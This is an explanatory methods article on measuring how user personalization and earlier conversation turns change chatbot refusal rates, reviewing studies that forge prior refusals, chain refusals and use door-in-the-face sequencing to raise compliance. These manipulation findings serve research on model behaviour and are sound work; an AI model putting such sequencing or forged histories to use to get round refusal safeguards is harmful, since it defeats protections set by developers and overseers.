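# Within-conversation and between-condition designs for measuring how personalization affects refusal

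## What are the two designs, and what does each one measure?

Within-conversation and between-condition designs both test whether a chatbot declines more or fewer requests when it has information about the user. In a within-conversation design, the experimenter makes the same request twice in one conversation, before and after the details about the user appear. In a between-condition design, the experimenter makes the request in separate conversations, some with those details and some without. The two designs can give different results for the same chatbot and request, because in the within-conversation design the chatbot has already answered once when it receives the request again.

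A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. Developers train these models to turn down some requests. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to give what the user asked for, and the refusal rate is the share of responses that are refusals. Experimenters need a rule for deciding which responses count. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. An automatic judge checked every message of a run, and a task counted as refused if the model declined at any point, since a model may begin a task and back out halfway. Some refusals also carry a formal label, such as the "refusal" stop reason described in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models. This label comes with the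 policy category that triggered it. An experimenter who counted only that label would probably miss refusals written in ordinary prose.

Personalizing context is information about the user that the model can read when it answers: a short biography, a stored memory, earlier messages. However much this may feel like acquaintance to the user, technically it is more text. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on long-term memory in chatbots, defines the memory store M as a set of written statements about the user. When the user types a query q in a new session, the model receives the prompt

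p = [M ∥ q]

where ∥ means joining one piece of text to the next. A note from months ago that the user is a locksmith, and the same fact typed a moment ago, both reach the model as words that stand near the question. An experimenter can therefore give the model this knowledge, or take it away, by adding or deleting a few lines.

### A subject that can start over

A session is one conversation that starts with an empty history. Experimenters usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each such request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic likewise has developers send the full conversation history with every request. If the experimenter leaves the history out, the model has no record of it. The experimenter can also rewrite the history, since Anthropic's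 API accepts earlier assistant turns that the model never produced.

Psychologists can't reset people between conditions. *Within-Subjects Designs* (Greenwald, 1976) discusses a researcher who gives the same volunteers three drugs and a placebo, twenty minutes apart, and tests their reaction time after each. Traces of one drug may still be present when the next test begins. The main remedy is to wait longer, which helps only to the extent that the effects wear off. A person who has heard and answered a question can't return to the state they were in before hearing it, but a researcher can return a model to that state by starting a new session, which requires one more call.

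The reset works only if the set-up carries nothing over from earlier sessions, though. OpenAI offers conversation objects that keep their history across sessions, and a setting that chains a new request to an earlier response. Anthropic has message threads in beta, in which the API holds the conversation and drops it after five minutes without a request. Developers have to switch these features on, so an experimenter can leave them off. Consumer apps with memory are a greater risk. In *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues warn that material from earlier sessions may influence later outputs when a model has memory. Two of the fourteen items on their checklist cover whether the researchers used a running chat or separate calls, and whether memory persisted across interactions. *The psychophysics of affect in large language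 models* (2026) includes a completed copy of the checklist, which states that no memory features were in use and that every call was independent. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a study of how carefully models handle causal claims, also used a separate session for each of its 480 responses.

A new session clears the conversation but not the effects of the model's training, and Feuerriegel and colleagues point out that the training data may include a study's materials. They also note that companies can change a commercial model without telling anyone. The second point matters more for a comparison of two conditions, and it is a good reason to run both conditions over the same days instead of one after the other.

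### The locksmith's question, turn by turn

In this example, a locksmith asks how to open a common door lock without its key. This is a mild dual-use request, meaning one with both honest and dishonest uses. People who have locked themselves out ask this, and a burglar might too.

In the within-conversation design, the user opens the session with the question and says nothing about herself. Suppose the model declines and suggests that she call a professional. She then writes that she is a locksmith and has just taken over a small shop, and the model replies politely. She repeats the question word for word, and the model answers again. The experimenter scores and compares the first and last answers. When the model produces the last answer, its input contains the question, its earlier refusal, the introduction, its polite reply, and the repeated question.

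The between-condition design needs two sessions. The first contains only the question, sent as a cold request, meaning a request that opens a session with no earlier turns. The second opens with a message that gives the introduction and then the question. The experimenter scores the single answer in each session. The model has not dealt with the question before in either session, and the two inputs differ only in the sentence or two about the locksmith.

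The placement of the introduction can distort a comparison of the two designs. In the single conversation, the introduction had its own turn, while in the separate session it shared a message with the question. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) reports a test of a similar difference, in which background information came in an earlier prompt, in the same prompt as the task, or in an uploaded file. In one condition, the model's answers varied when the information came earlier, but were the same in every run when it came in the same prompt or in a file. The test measured the variety of answers, not refusal, so the size of the effect does not apply to the locksmith example. Still, an experimenter who wants to compare the two designs should deliver the introduction the same way in both.

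A single run of either design would provide very little evidence, because a model can give different outputs to identical prompts. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that hardware can cause differences even with the randomness setting at zero. The experimenter therefore has to repeat each trial and measure the rate of refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how a large request affects the answer to a smaller one that follows, first drew four cold samples per item from Claude Opus 5 and took the share of refusals, which was 0.75 for one item. Four samples can give only a coarse figure. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* used ten trials for each combination of model, scenario and condition. It kept each model's default randomness setting, partly because repeating trials would be pointless if the output were fully deterministic.

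### Four refusal rates

The model's answers fall into four cells, depending on whether the user has already made the same request in this session and whether the personalizing context is present. Each cell has its own refusal rate. In the notation, the first digit is 1 if the user has already made the request, and the second is 1 if the context is present.

| | Context absent | Context present |
|---|---|---|
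| No earlier ask in the session | p00 | p01 |
| Earlier ask in the session | p10 | p11 |

For the lock question, p00 is the refusal rate for a stranger who opens with the question, and p01 is the rate for the locksmith who introduces herself before asking. When the user asks twice, p10 is the refusal rate on the second ask for a stranger who chats about something neutral in between, and p11 is the rate on the second ask for the locksmith who introduces herself in between.

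The within-conversation design compares p11, the refusal rate at the second ask in a single conversation, with p00, the refusal rate for the cold question. The between-condition design compares p01, the refusal rate when the introduction comes first, with p00. Suppose p00 is 40%, p01 is 30% and p11 is 15%, each measured over 100 sessions. The between-condition design then shows a fall of 10 percentage points, and the within-conversation design shows a fall of 25.

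Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 10 points are the effect of an introduction when a locksmith asks once. The 25 points are the difference between a locksmith's first attempt and her second, after she has explained herself, so they combine the effect of the introduction with the effect of asking again. Neither comparison includes p10, the cell that would show the effect of asking again alone.

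Asking again in the same conversation may not itself change the response. On the mental-imagery tasks in *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored about the same whether all the items were in one conversation or each had a fresh one. But those tasks were scored puzzles, so the result may not apply to a model that has just refused a request.

The cell p11 also averages over two kinds of session. In some, the model refused the first request, and the locksmith is trying again. In others, the model complied, and she is asking for something she already has. Few real users would do that in the same words, and it is not obvious what a refusal would mean in that case. The cells p00 and p01 do not have this problem, because nothing comes before the request except the context in p01.

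Researchers also have to choose what the "context present" condition contains. If the locksmith's introduction lowers the refusal rate, her trade may be the reason, or any friendly self-description might have had the same effect. Yildirim's study can separate such explanations because it ran each task with no biography, with a bland one (a project coordinator who reads, watches films and sometimes travels), and with the same bland biography plus one sentence disclosing a mental health condition. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of having a biography at all, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the disclosure. The equivalent for the lock question would be a third set of sessions in which the user says she works in an office. The single-conversation design could add the same comparison by having some users introduce themselves as locksmiths between the two asks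 and others as office workers.

### Sharing a conversation and sharing requests

People often choose a single conversation because it compares each request with itself. This is useful because models refuse some requests nearly every time and others almost never, so if the context condition happened to get the milder requests, the context would appear to lower refusals. But whether the two conditions use the same requests is independent of whether they share a conversation.

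The experimenter can use the same requests in separate sessions. They run the lock question and a hundred others, each with and without the introduction, and compare the two responses to each request. Two responses to the same request, from the same model under two conditions, form a matched pair. The pair is discordant if only one of the responses is a refusal. Yildirim used this method, running all 176 tasks of AgentHarm, a public benchmark of tasks for models with tools, under every biography condition and pairing the results by model and task.

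*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) edited one feature in each of 116 prompts and put both versions to the same eight models. It then compared refusals with McNemar's test, which is designed for paired yes-or-no outcomes and relies on the discordant pairs, those in which the two outcomes differ. In 39 of the prompts, the edited feature was the requester's motivation, which comes close to telling the model something about the user. The pairs are not strictly matched, because the edit changes the request itself, but the arithmetic is the same.

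The opposite combination uses different requests in one conversation. An experimenter could ask about the lock before the locksmith introduces herself and about a burglar alarm afterwards. The model would not get the same question twice, but any difference between the two answers could come from the difference between locks and alarms. In *MacBehaviour*, a software package for running behavioural experiments on language models, Duan, Li and Cai (2024) avoid this problem by using two versions of each made-up personal name. A name that ends in an open syllable in one conversation ends in a closed syllable in another, so every conversation includes both conditions and the other version of each name appears in a different conversation.

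### What plays the part of the subject?

Psychology has older terms for these designs. In a within-subject design each person gets several or all of the treatments, and in a between-subject design each person gets only one. Greenwald notes that in a within-subject design the person serves "as his own control", so differences between people are removed from the comparison. He also notes that a within-subject study with k treatments may need fewer than 1/k as many people as a between-subject study for the same sensitivity.

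Three kinds of interference count against this. People get better with practice. They may notice what varies between treatments and respond to their guess about its purpose, which Greenwald calls sensitization. One treatment may also still be having an effect during the next, which is carryover. All three have plausible counterparts in the locksmith's single conversation, perhaps sensitization most of all, because a user who is refused, mentions a suitable profession and asks again has made it fairly clear that the profession is meant to get the request accepted.

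Greenwald argued that the better design is often the one that resembles the situation to which the results should apply, so he did not conclude that psychologists should keep to between-subject designs. He pointed out that a single treatment is itself a context. Similarly, a cold request is a particular situation rather than a neutral baseline.

Applying these terms to chatbots requires deciding who the subject is, and papers differ on this. Duan and colleagues treat the model as a participant. They liken many trials in one conversation to an ordinary psychological experiment, and one trial per conversation to a study in which each participant completes a single trial. On this reading, each conversation corresponds to one person.

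Statisticians who work on the evaluation of models tend to put the question or request in that place. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, calls the questions "the repeated-measures unit", with several models answering each one. If two conditions take the place of his several models, the score of one request under one condition is

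s = μ + α + δ + γ

where s is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, μ is the overall average, α is the effect of the condition, δ is the tendency of that particular request to draw refusals, and γ is noise. The term δ is the same in both conditions. It disappears when the experimenter subtracts one score from the other, just as differences between people disappear in Greenwald's account, and the subtraction works whether or not the two responses come from the same conversation.

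The choice of unit also determines how far a result generalizes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger population of questions. On that view, a thousand sessions with the lock question give a very precise refusal rate for that question but almost no information about requests in general. Generalizing to other requests requires testing more requests, and running more sessions per request is no substitute. Even then, the result doesn't generalize to other models, because every response comes from the one under test.

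Whether a study is between-subject or within-subject can therefore depend on what counts as the subject. Yildirim's study is between-subject if the subject is the session, because no session had more than one biography condition, and within-subject if it is the task, because every task was run under all the conditions. Greenwald had noticed the same thing about experiments on people. In his example on persuasion, each volunteer reads two messages, so the study is within-subject for the messages, but the credibility of the source may vary only between volunteers.

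## What do earlier turns do to the next answer?

When the locksmith repeats her question in the same conversation, the model may answer differently for reasons unrelated to her trade. This change is p10 − p00, the refusal rate on a second ask minus the rate on a first ask, both measured when the model has no information about the user. It is a form of carryover, which produces order effects, or changes in an answer caused by the request's place in a sequence.

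Researchers measured how earlier turns affect refusals in several experiments in 2026, all without personalizing context. Some earlier turns lowered compliance (the share of responses that give the user what they asked for) by more than 30 percentage points, and others raised it by as much. In most of the experiments, they reported compliance instead of the refusal rate. The two do not add up to 100%, because a model can also give the user part of what they asked for. Some researchers wrote the earlier answers themselves and presented them to the model as its own, while others kept the model's actual answers.

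### Earlier answers that the model never gave

In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) wrote the earlier answers themselves. Their benchmark, 3R-Bench, contains 150 computer security questions posted on a public forum. Three security experts chose 50 benign questions, 50 high-risk ones and 50 ambiguous ones. The ambiguous questions are dual-use or leave it unclear whether the user has permission. The lock question would be ambiguous in this sense.

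The researchers put the questions to eight models and sorted the responses into four outcomes: refusal, full compliance, bounded assistance, and provider block. Bounded assistance is useful but leaves out the part that would let the user carry out the task. In a provider block, the company's systems stop the request and the model returns no answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the eight models, labelled the responses. The three experts checked 200 of the labels and, after discussion, agreed with all of them.

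In the main comparison, each model received every ambiguous question under three conditions. In the first, there were no earlier turns. In the second, the history contained the same question twice, and the assistant had declined both times. In the third, the assistant had helped both times. The final question was identical in all three, so any two conditions can be compared across 400 matched pairs, one for each combination of model and question.

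| | Refusal | Bounded assistance | Full compliance | Provider block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold request | 9 | 76 | 301 (75.3%) | 14 |
| After two refusals | 35 | 128 | 231 (57.8%) | 6 |
| After two acceptances | 7 | 57 | 324 (81.0%) | 12 |

Compliance fell by 17.5 points after the refusals (95% interval 12.0 to 23.0) and rose by 5.75 points after the acceptances. Most of the compliance lost after the refusals became partial help, and outright refusals rose only from 9 (2.3%) to 35 (8.8%). Counting only outright refusals would therefore give a carryover effect of 6.5 points in these data, while counting everything short of full compliance would give 17.5.

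The effect also varied widely between models. GLM-5 complied with 38 of the 50 questions when there were no earlier turns and only 19 after the refusals, while Qwen3-Next went from 48 to 46. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 47 without earlier turns, and this one model complied less often after two acceptances (35) than after two refusals (39).

To test whether the history has to be about the same request, Yang and colleagues took 20 of the ambiguous questions and added a history in which the assistant twice helped with an ordinary password reset, in answers of about the same length. Out of 160 trials per condition, the models complied 67 times after refusals of the same question, 108 times after the password-reset history, and 123 times after acceptances of the same question. Compliance was therefore 25.6 percentage points higher after the password-reset history than after refusals, compared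 with 35.0 points higher after acceptances of the same question. Perhaps any helpful exchange makes a model more willing. It is also possible that the password-reset history had no effect and the refusals lowered compliance. The control cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not include a condition without a history.

The rise in compliance after acceptances is less certain than the fall after refusals, which appeared in both of two other panels. The rise did not appear in the smaller panel of 20 questions and five models, with three responses per condition. Compliance there was 93.0% when questions were asked cold, 74.3% after refusals and 90.0% after acceptances. In the other panel, which put ten questions to all eight models, compliance was higher after acceptances than cold in each of three rounds.

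Two forged refusals had almost no effect on the benign questions, and the models still complied in 397 of 400 cases. Models answer such questions nearly every time anyway. A study of personalization that used mostly mild requests would probably also see little carryover, but that result might not hold for requests that models sometimes refuse.

All of these histories were fabricated, so the experimenter could choose which questions followed a refusal. In a real conversation, earlier refusals reflect what the model already tends to refuse, so early and late refusals would be correlated even if the history had no influence. Fabricating the answers removes this confound because each question appears both after a refusal and after a non-refusal.

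The models answered three quarters of these questions when asked without any history, so most of the forged refusals declined questions that the model would have answered. In the locksmith's conversation, the model wrote the refusal itself, with its own reasons and suggestion of a professional, in response to a question it does refuse. The forged histories also contained two earlier requests, while the locksmith's contains one. The 17.5-point difference is good evidence that a refusal in the history can change the next answer, but it does not estimate p10 − p00 for any real conversation.

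Another experiment in the same study used a history of cooperation. The user presented a task, received an explanation, a feasibility assessment and a limited demonstration in successive turns, and then asked for another version of the demonstration. The assistant's earlier replies were again prepared in advance. Across 75 questions and eight models, compliance was 74.2% for the direct request and 57.2% at the end of the dialogue. This time most of the change was in refusals, which rose from 3.8% of responses (23 of 600) to 27.0% (162 of 600). Compliance fell even on benign questions, from 199 of 200 responses to 180.

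This is hard to reconcile with the idea that earlier help makes later help more likely. One possible explanation is that a model that sees the whole dialogue can infer what the separate steps add up to. Responses referred to the earlier conversation in 57 of the 105 cases that changed from compliance to refusal, compared with 14 of the 298 cases in which the model complied both times. But this explanation does not fit well with the fall on benign questions, which have no harmful purpose to recognize. The comparison is also less clean than the one with forged refusals, because the user asks for another version in the last message of the dialogue but not in the direct request.

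The models again differed. Out of 75 requests, Claude Opus 4.6's refusals rose from 1 to 37 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5 to 53, while GLM-5 and Qwen3-Next refused nothing in either condition. Compliance rose for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, but the whole rise may be due to the provider blocking 19 and 10 of their direct requests, respectively, and none at the end of the dialogues.

### Does one refusal lead to the next?

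Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, let the models answer for themselves and looked for runs of refusals. They built conversations of 20 turns out of questions from existing datasets and labelled each answer as a refusal or not. They then treated the labels as a Markov chain, a description of a process that moves between states, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. This chain has two states, R for a refusal and N for any other answer. P(R | R) is the probability that a refusal follows a refusal, and P(N | N) is the probability that a non-refusal follows a non-refusal. Their sum is the trace of the chain:

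trace = P(R | R) + P(N | N)

Suppose that a model refuses 70% of the time whatever it did before. Then P(R | R) is 0.7, P(N | N) is 0.3, and the trace is 1. Any other constant refusal rate also gives a trace of 1. And because P(N | N) equals 1 − P(R | N), the formula is the same as

trace = 1 + P(R | R) − P(R | N)

The trace minus 1 is the refusal rate after a refusal minus the refusal rate after any other answer. A trace above 1 means the model tends to repeat the kind of answer it just gave.

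For refusals, the trace was well above 1, averaging 1.57 on SORRY-Bench and 1.59 on Do-Not-Answer across three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS 20B). Both are public sets of questions that models should decline. On both sets, the models refused about 90% of the time after a refusal, but after any other answer they refused 33% of the time on SORRY-Bench and 30% on Do-Not-Answer. For factual errors, the traces were only 1.12 and 1.13. Simhi and colleagues conclude that conversation history biases models towards repeating themselves, and that this effect is strongest for refusals.

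The traces do not establish this, because the researchers placed each question next to the one most similar to it in meaning, to make the conversations coherent. A model is likely to treat two similar questions alike even if it remembers nothing. Suppose that a model refuses 90% of questions on half of all topics and 20% on the other half, that neighbouring questions always share a topic, and that the model ignores everything earlier in the conversation. A refusal then suggests that the conversation is on a topic the model usually refuses to discuss, so it will probably refuse the next question too. In this example P(R | R) is 0.77, P(N | N) is 0.72, and the trace is 1.49, without any carryover.

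The researchers also shuffled the questions, and the traces fell to 1.09 and 1.04. They take this to mean that carryover fades without a coherent topic. They may be right, but the forgetful model in the example would produce the same fall, because shuffling separates the similar questions.

In a more informative test, the researchers held the question fixed. Using only Llama 3.1, they compared responses to questions that had appeared both after a refusal and after a different answer. The two probabilities then added up to about 1.17 on SORRY-Bench and 1.05 on Do-Not-Answer, which means the previous answer shifted the refusal rate by about 17 and 5 points, compared with nearly 60 in the original traces. Those traces came from three models, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but the similarity of neighbouring questions probably explains most of the original effect.

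This is only a partial explanation. Among the questions that appeared in more than one conversation, Llama refused about 10% on SORRY-Bench and 16% on Do-Not-Answer in one conversation but gave a different answer in another. The models in these runs always chose the most probable next word, so chance should play almost no part in the answers, and something in the history changed the outcome for those questions.

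A cold baseline, the refusal rate of each question asked on its own, would help to separate the two explanations. One could use it to work out what trace the ordering would produce without memory, and only the excess over that would be evidence of carryover. Simhi and colleagues do not report such a baseline. Each of their conversations also opened with a prepared example in which the assistant declines a question, so none began from an empty history. They identified refusals by searching for phrases, including common ones such as "do not". In a manual check of 900 answers, covering all the behaviours in the study, the labels were wrong 6.5% of the time on average.

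For each model, the researchers also averaged the internal activity at the start of refusals and at the start of other answers, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was between 34 and 67 degrees for refusals and between 6 and 14 degrees for factual errors. Across models and datasets, larger angles went with larger traces, and the researchers describe the gap between the two states as a trap that the conversation has trouble leaving. However, when they shuffled the questions, the angles stayed about the same while the traces fell almost to 1. The angle therefore seems to measure how distinct refusing is from answering inside the model, rather than how much the last answer influences the next.

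### One harmless question, and one unrelated refusal

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* has a cold baseline and a fixed final request, both of which the Markov chain study lacks, and it keeps the models' own replies in the history. It is named after a social psychology technique in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after declining the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one.

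The study used 60 requests for a verdict. Each asks the model which institution of some kind, such as an airline or an advertising agency, it considers the worst in a certain respect. Nine models received every request ten times in each of four arms:

- In the cold arm, the request opened the session.
- In the door-in-the-face arm, the model first received a much more extreme version of the same request, which it usually declined.
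- In the warm-up arm, it first answered a harmless factual question on the same subject, for example what advertising agencies do.
- In the unrelated-refusal arm, it first received the extreme version of a different request, on another subject.

A final answer counted as compliance only if two other models both classified it that way. The study chose requests that Claude Opus 5 had refused in earlier cold trials, so it measured cold compliance again to keep regression to the mean from distorting the comparison. The table gives cold compliance and the change from it in percentage points. The changes after an unrelated refusal are relative to a separate cold measurement, which was within about two points of the one shown.

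| Model | Cold compliance | After a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal | After declining a larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | −18.5 | +16.8 | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | −3.7 | +0.3 | +13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | −6.2 | +10.7 | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | −15.6 | −6.5 | +16.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | −29.5 | −30.5 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | −17.8 | −23.8 | −15.5 |
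| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | −34.5 | −12.8 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | −24.0 | −25.8 | −23.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | −10.5 | −11.8 | −2.2 |

The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, with a pooled drop of 17.8 points. This may be the most surprising result in the carryover literature, because the history gives a model no reason for caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with about three in ten requests when nothing preceded them, and with almost none after it had answered a harmless question on the same subject. The effect was statistically clear on seven models. The other two, Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.5, already complied so rarely that their rates could hardly drop further.

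The result also affects studies that use separate sessions. If the locksmith introduces herself in one message and asks her question in the next, the harmless first exchange might change the answer, whatever she says about herself. Putting the introduction and the question in the same message avoids this problem.

The fall does not seem to happen in conversations generally, though. In a second experiment, six of the models received requests from public benchmarks that they had sometimes refused, and the harmless question made no difference or raised compliance slightly. Those requests are mostly for something usable, such as instructions or a text to send, while the 60 constructed ones are only for an opinion. The study does not establish that this difference explains the results.

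An unrelated refusal raised compliance on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, had no clear effect on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, and lowered compliance on the other five models. The study attributes the split to model families, and compliance did fall on all the OpenAI and Google models. But the largest rise (+16.8 points) and the largest fall (−30.5 points) were both on Anthropic models, so the developer alone doesn't predict whether compliance will rise or fall.

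The effect also depends on the type of request. On the benchmark requests, an unrelated refusal lowered compliance for every model with at least 20 requests in the test, including Claude Opus 5. The reported contrasts imply that its compliance fell by about 17 points, roughly as much as it rose on the opinion requests. The size of this fall is very uncertain because the estimate comes from 30 requests with one trial each.

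Compliance changes varied most across models when the model had first declined a larger version of the same request, from a rise of 36.5 points on Claude Opus 5 to a fall of 23.0 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These two models had similar compliance rates without earlier turns, so that rate does not predict the direction of the change either. The two models also moved in opposite directions on the same requests, with compliance rising on Opus 5 and falling on Gemini 3.1 Pro for 29 of the 60. On every model, compliance was between 0.7 and 22.8 points higher after a refusal of the larger version than after an unrelated refusal. The study suggests that a model tends to stay consistent with what its last refusal covered, and that a more modest request can fall outside it.

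That explanation, if correct, would not help the locksmith much, because she repeats the request the model just declined instead of making a smaller one. But she also adds a reason, and the study did not test whether adding a reason matters. Greenwald's sensitization could also influence the answer. None of the 5,400 final replies in the door-in-the-face arm mentioned a persuasion tactic, though a model could presumably respond to a tactic without mentioning it.

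### Longer effects, and answers other than refusals

Earlier turns can affect more than the next answer. One test covered 40 manual sessions in the ChatGPT web interface, which ran on GPT-5.1 at the time. Thirty of the sessions began with an uploaded copyrighted image and a request to remove its watermark, which ChatGPT declined. In those sessions, it then declined 116 of 120 requests for new, unrelated and harmless images, but still fulfilled requests for text. It declined none of the 40 image requests in the ten control sessions.

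The contrast is too large to be chance, but it comes from a single product, and a web interface may have safety filters in addition to the model, so the test cannot show which was responsible. Either way, one refusal could spoil every later trial in a session run through such an interface. Putting unrelated requests between two measurements would not necessarily prevent this.

Some of the clearest evidence that carryover has no fixed direction comes from questions that have nothing to do with refusal. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open-weight models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He inserted the model's first answer, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and measured how far the second answer moved. The two conversations differ in a single word, so nothing else can explain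 a difference. The measure is

κ = ℓ(q₂ | Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | No)

where ℓ is the log-odds of a "Yes" to the second question, that is, the logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". A positive κ means that the first answer pulled the second the same way.

A negative κ is sometimes sensible. Someone who has said that chess is a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the content of the questions cannot explain the difference between models, because all the models received the same 3,600 pairs and the share with a positive κ ranged from 12% in one model to 100% in another. In one version of Qwen3 4B, changing the instructions at the start of the conversation was enough to move the share from 12%, with instructions to answer as a member of the public in an opinion survey, to 81%, with instructions to be a helpful assistant.

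Armstrong also found that giving an answer shifts a model's internal activity along a direction that is largely the same for all topics. When he removed that direction from the model's computations, at most 17% of the influence on later answers remained. Although the direction is stable, the shift's effect on the next answer can reverse depending on the question, the model or the instructions. In some models, it is reversed for most questions. Whether refusals work this way is an open question, since the answers he studied were single words and he supplied the first one himself.

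### Why a constant correction fails

Carryover varies too much between models and types of request for an experimenter to isolate the effect of personalization in a within-conversation study by subtracting a fixed number of points. On the opinion requests, a correction equal to the pooled 17.8-point fall in compliance after a harmless question would be about right for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would leave nearly 17 points of carryover in GPT-5 mini's result. It would be 14 points too large for Claude Opus 4.8, which had only 3.7 points of compliance to lose. On the benchmark requests, where the harmless question did not lower compliance, the same correction would introduce an error of about 18 points.

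Using a separate correction for each model would not be enough either. An unrelated refusal seems to raise Claude Opus 5's figures on one set of requests and lower them on another, and in Armstrong's experiment new instructions reversed the usual direction of the effect within one model. Eight of the nine models in the door-in-the-face study were not fixed versions, so their figures may go out of date.

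A more basic gap is that none of these experiments put the same request to a model twice while keeping the model's own first answer, as happens with the locksmith. Yang and colleagues repeated the request but forged the answers, and the door-in-the-face study kept the answers but changed the request. Their results suggest that p10 − p00 could be large but do not establish its sign. An experimenter who needs its value has to measure it with the study's own model, requests and instructions.

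## How can the effect of personalization be separated from the effect of asking twice?

The missing rate, p10, comes from conversations in which the user makes the request twice and reveals nothing about herself. With all four refusal rates, the experimenter can split the before-and-after result into three parts:

p11 − p00 = (p01 − p00) + (p10 − p00) + (p11 − p10 − p01 + p00)

Everything on the right cancels except p11 and one −p00, so the equation holds for any four numbers, however models behave. The requests do need to be the same in every cell, because otherwise differences between them would end up in one of the parts.

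The difference p01 − p00 is the effect of personalization when the user asks only once. The difference p10 − p00 is the effect of repetition when the user gives no introduction. The rest of the before-and-after result is the interaction, which is the change the introduction makes at a second ask (p11 − p10) minus the change it makes at a first ask (p01 − p00). If the introduction changes the refusal rate by the same number of points both times, the interaction is zero, and the before-and-after result is the sum of the personalization and repetition effects.

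Epidemiologists split the joint effect of two exposures on disease risk in the same way. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* credits the formula to Rothman and Greenland and calls the leftover part the absolute excess risk due to interaction.

### An invented example

In this invented example, the model refuses the lock question 50% of the time when a stranger asks it once (p00) and 40% of the time when a locksmith introduces herself and then asks it once (p01). When the user asks twice, the model refuses the second request 62% of the time if the user remains a stranger (p10) and 55% of the time if she introduces herself as a locksmith between the two requests (p11).

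| Comparison | Calculation | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, in one conversation | p11 − p00 = 55 − 50 | +5 points |
| Separate sessions | p01 − p00 = 40 − 50 | −10 points |
| Second asks, with and without the introduction | p11 − p10 = 55 − 62 | −7 points |

Personalization contributes −10 points, repetition +12 and the interaction +3, which add up to the 5-point rise. The introduction lowers the refusal rate at both asks, but repetition raises it by more, so someone who saw only the before-and-after comparison would conclude that the model refuses locksmiths more often than strangers.

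The difference between the 10-point and 7-point falls is the interaction, and both figures are correct. A developer who wants to know whether a stored memory of the user's profession changes the answers to new questions needs the 10-point figure. The 7-point figure is more useful to a user who has already asked and wonders whether explaining herself will help. The introduction might have less effect at the second ask because the model tends to stick to its earlier refusal, or because a profession mentioned right after a refusal is less convincing. The four rates are not enough to separate these explanations.

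The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion in real data too. In Til Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with a request was 16.0 points lower after a larger version of it than with no earlier message, but 13.5 points higher than after a harmless question. Jordan reports that using the harmless question as the baseline would have changed the conclusion for five of the nine models. The study used the request with no earlier message as its baseline because it was designed to test whether making a larger request first works better than asking directly.

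Whether an interaction exists can also depend on the scale. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of reporting guidelines, distinguishes between effects expressed as differences and effects expressed as ratios. If p11 were 52% instead of 55%, the introduction would lower the refusal rate by 10 points at either ask, so the interaction in points would be zero. But it would remove 20% of the refusals at the first ask and only 16% at the second, so there would still be an interaction in ratios.

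The interaction is also the hardest part to measure, because its estimate combines the sampling errors of four rates instead of two. With 100 independent sessions in each cell, the 95% interval would be about ±14 points for the 10-point fall and about ±19 points for the interaction. Distinguishing a 3-point interaction from zero would take more than 4,000 sessions per cell, so most studies can rule out a large interaction but not a small one.

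### What to put between the two asks

The conversations that supply p10 are called a repeat control. They follow the same sequence as the locksmith's conversation, but replace her introduction with two sentences about something else, such as a local bridge that has reopened after repairs.

The neutral sentences should contain nothing about who the user is or why she wants to open the lock. They should also be statements if the introduction consists of statements, because a harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models in Jordan's main experiment. A control containing a question would add that effect to p10 but not to p11.

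We can't assume that a remark about a bridge has no effect. Jordan notes that the study had no first turn that was both harmless and unrelated to the request. But p11 − p10 is still useful if the remark has the same incidental effects as the introduction, such as making the conversation longer and interrupting the subject.

The introduction and the remark should match in length and position. A long introduction puts more text between the model's first refusal and the repeated question than a short remark would, which might weaken the refusal's influence. If the introduction has its own turn while the remark shares a message with the question, the conversation with the introduction also contains an extra reply from the model.

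The model's replies may still differ. It might congratulate a locksmith on her new shop in a full paragraph but answer the remark about the bridge in a single line. The experimenter can treat this difference as part of the introduction's effect, or insert the same prepared reply in both conversations. A prepared reply isolates the effect of the user's words, but the model then continues from something it didn't write.

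The remark also affects p10 − p00. If the cold question comes without the remark, this difference combines the effects of the remark and of repetition. To measure repetition alone, an experimenter can put the remark before the cold question, in the same message, and use that as p00. In the p01 sessions, the introduction should then also be in the same message as the question.

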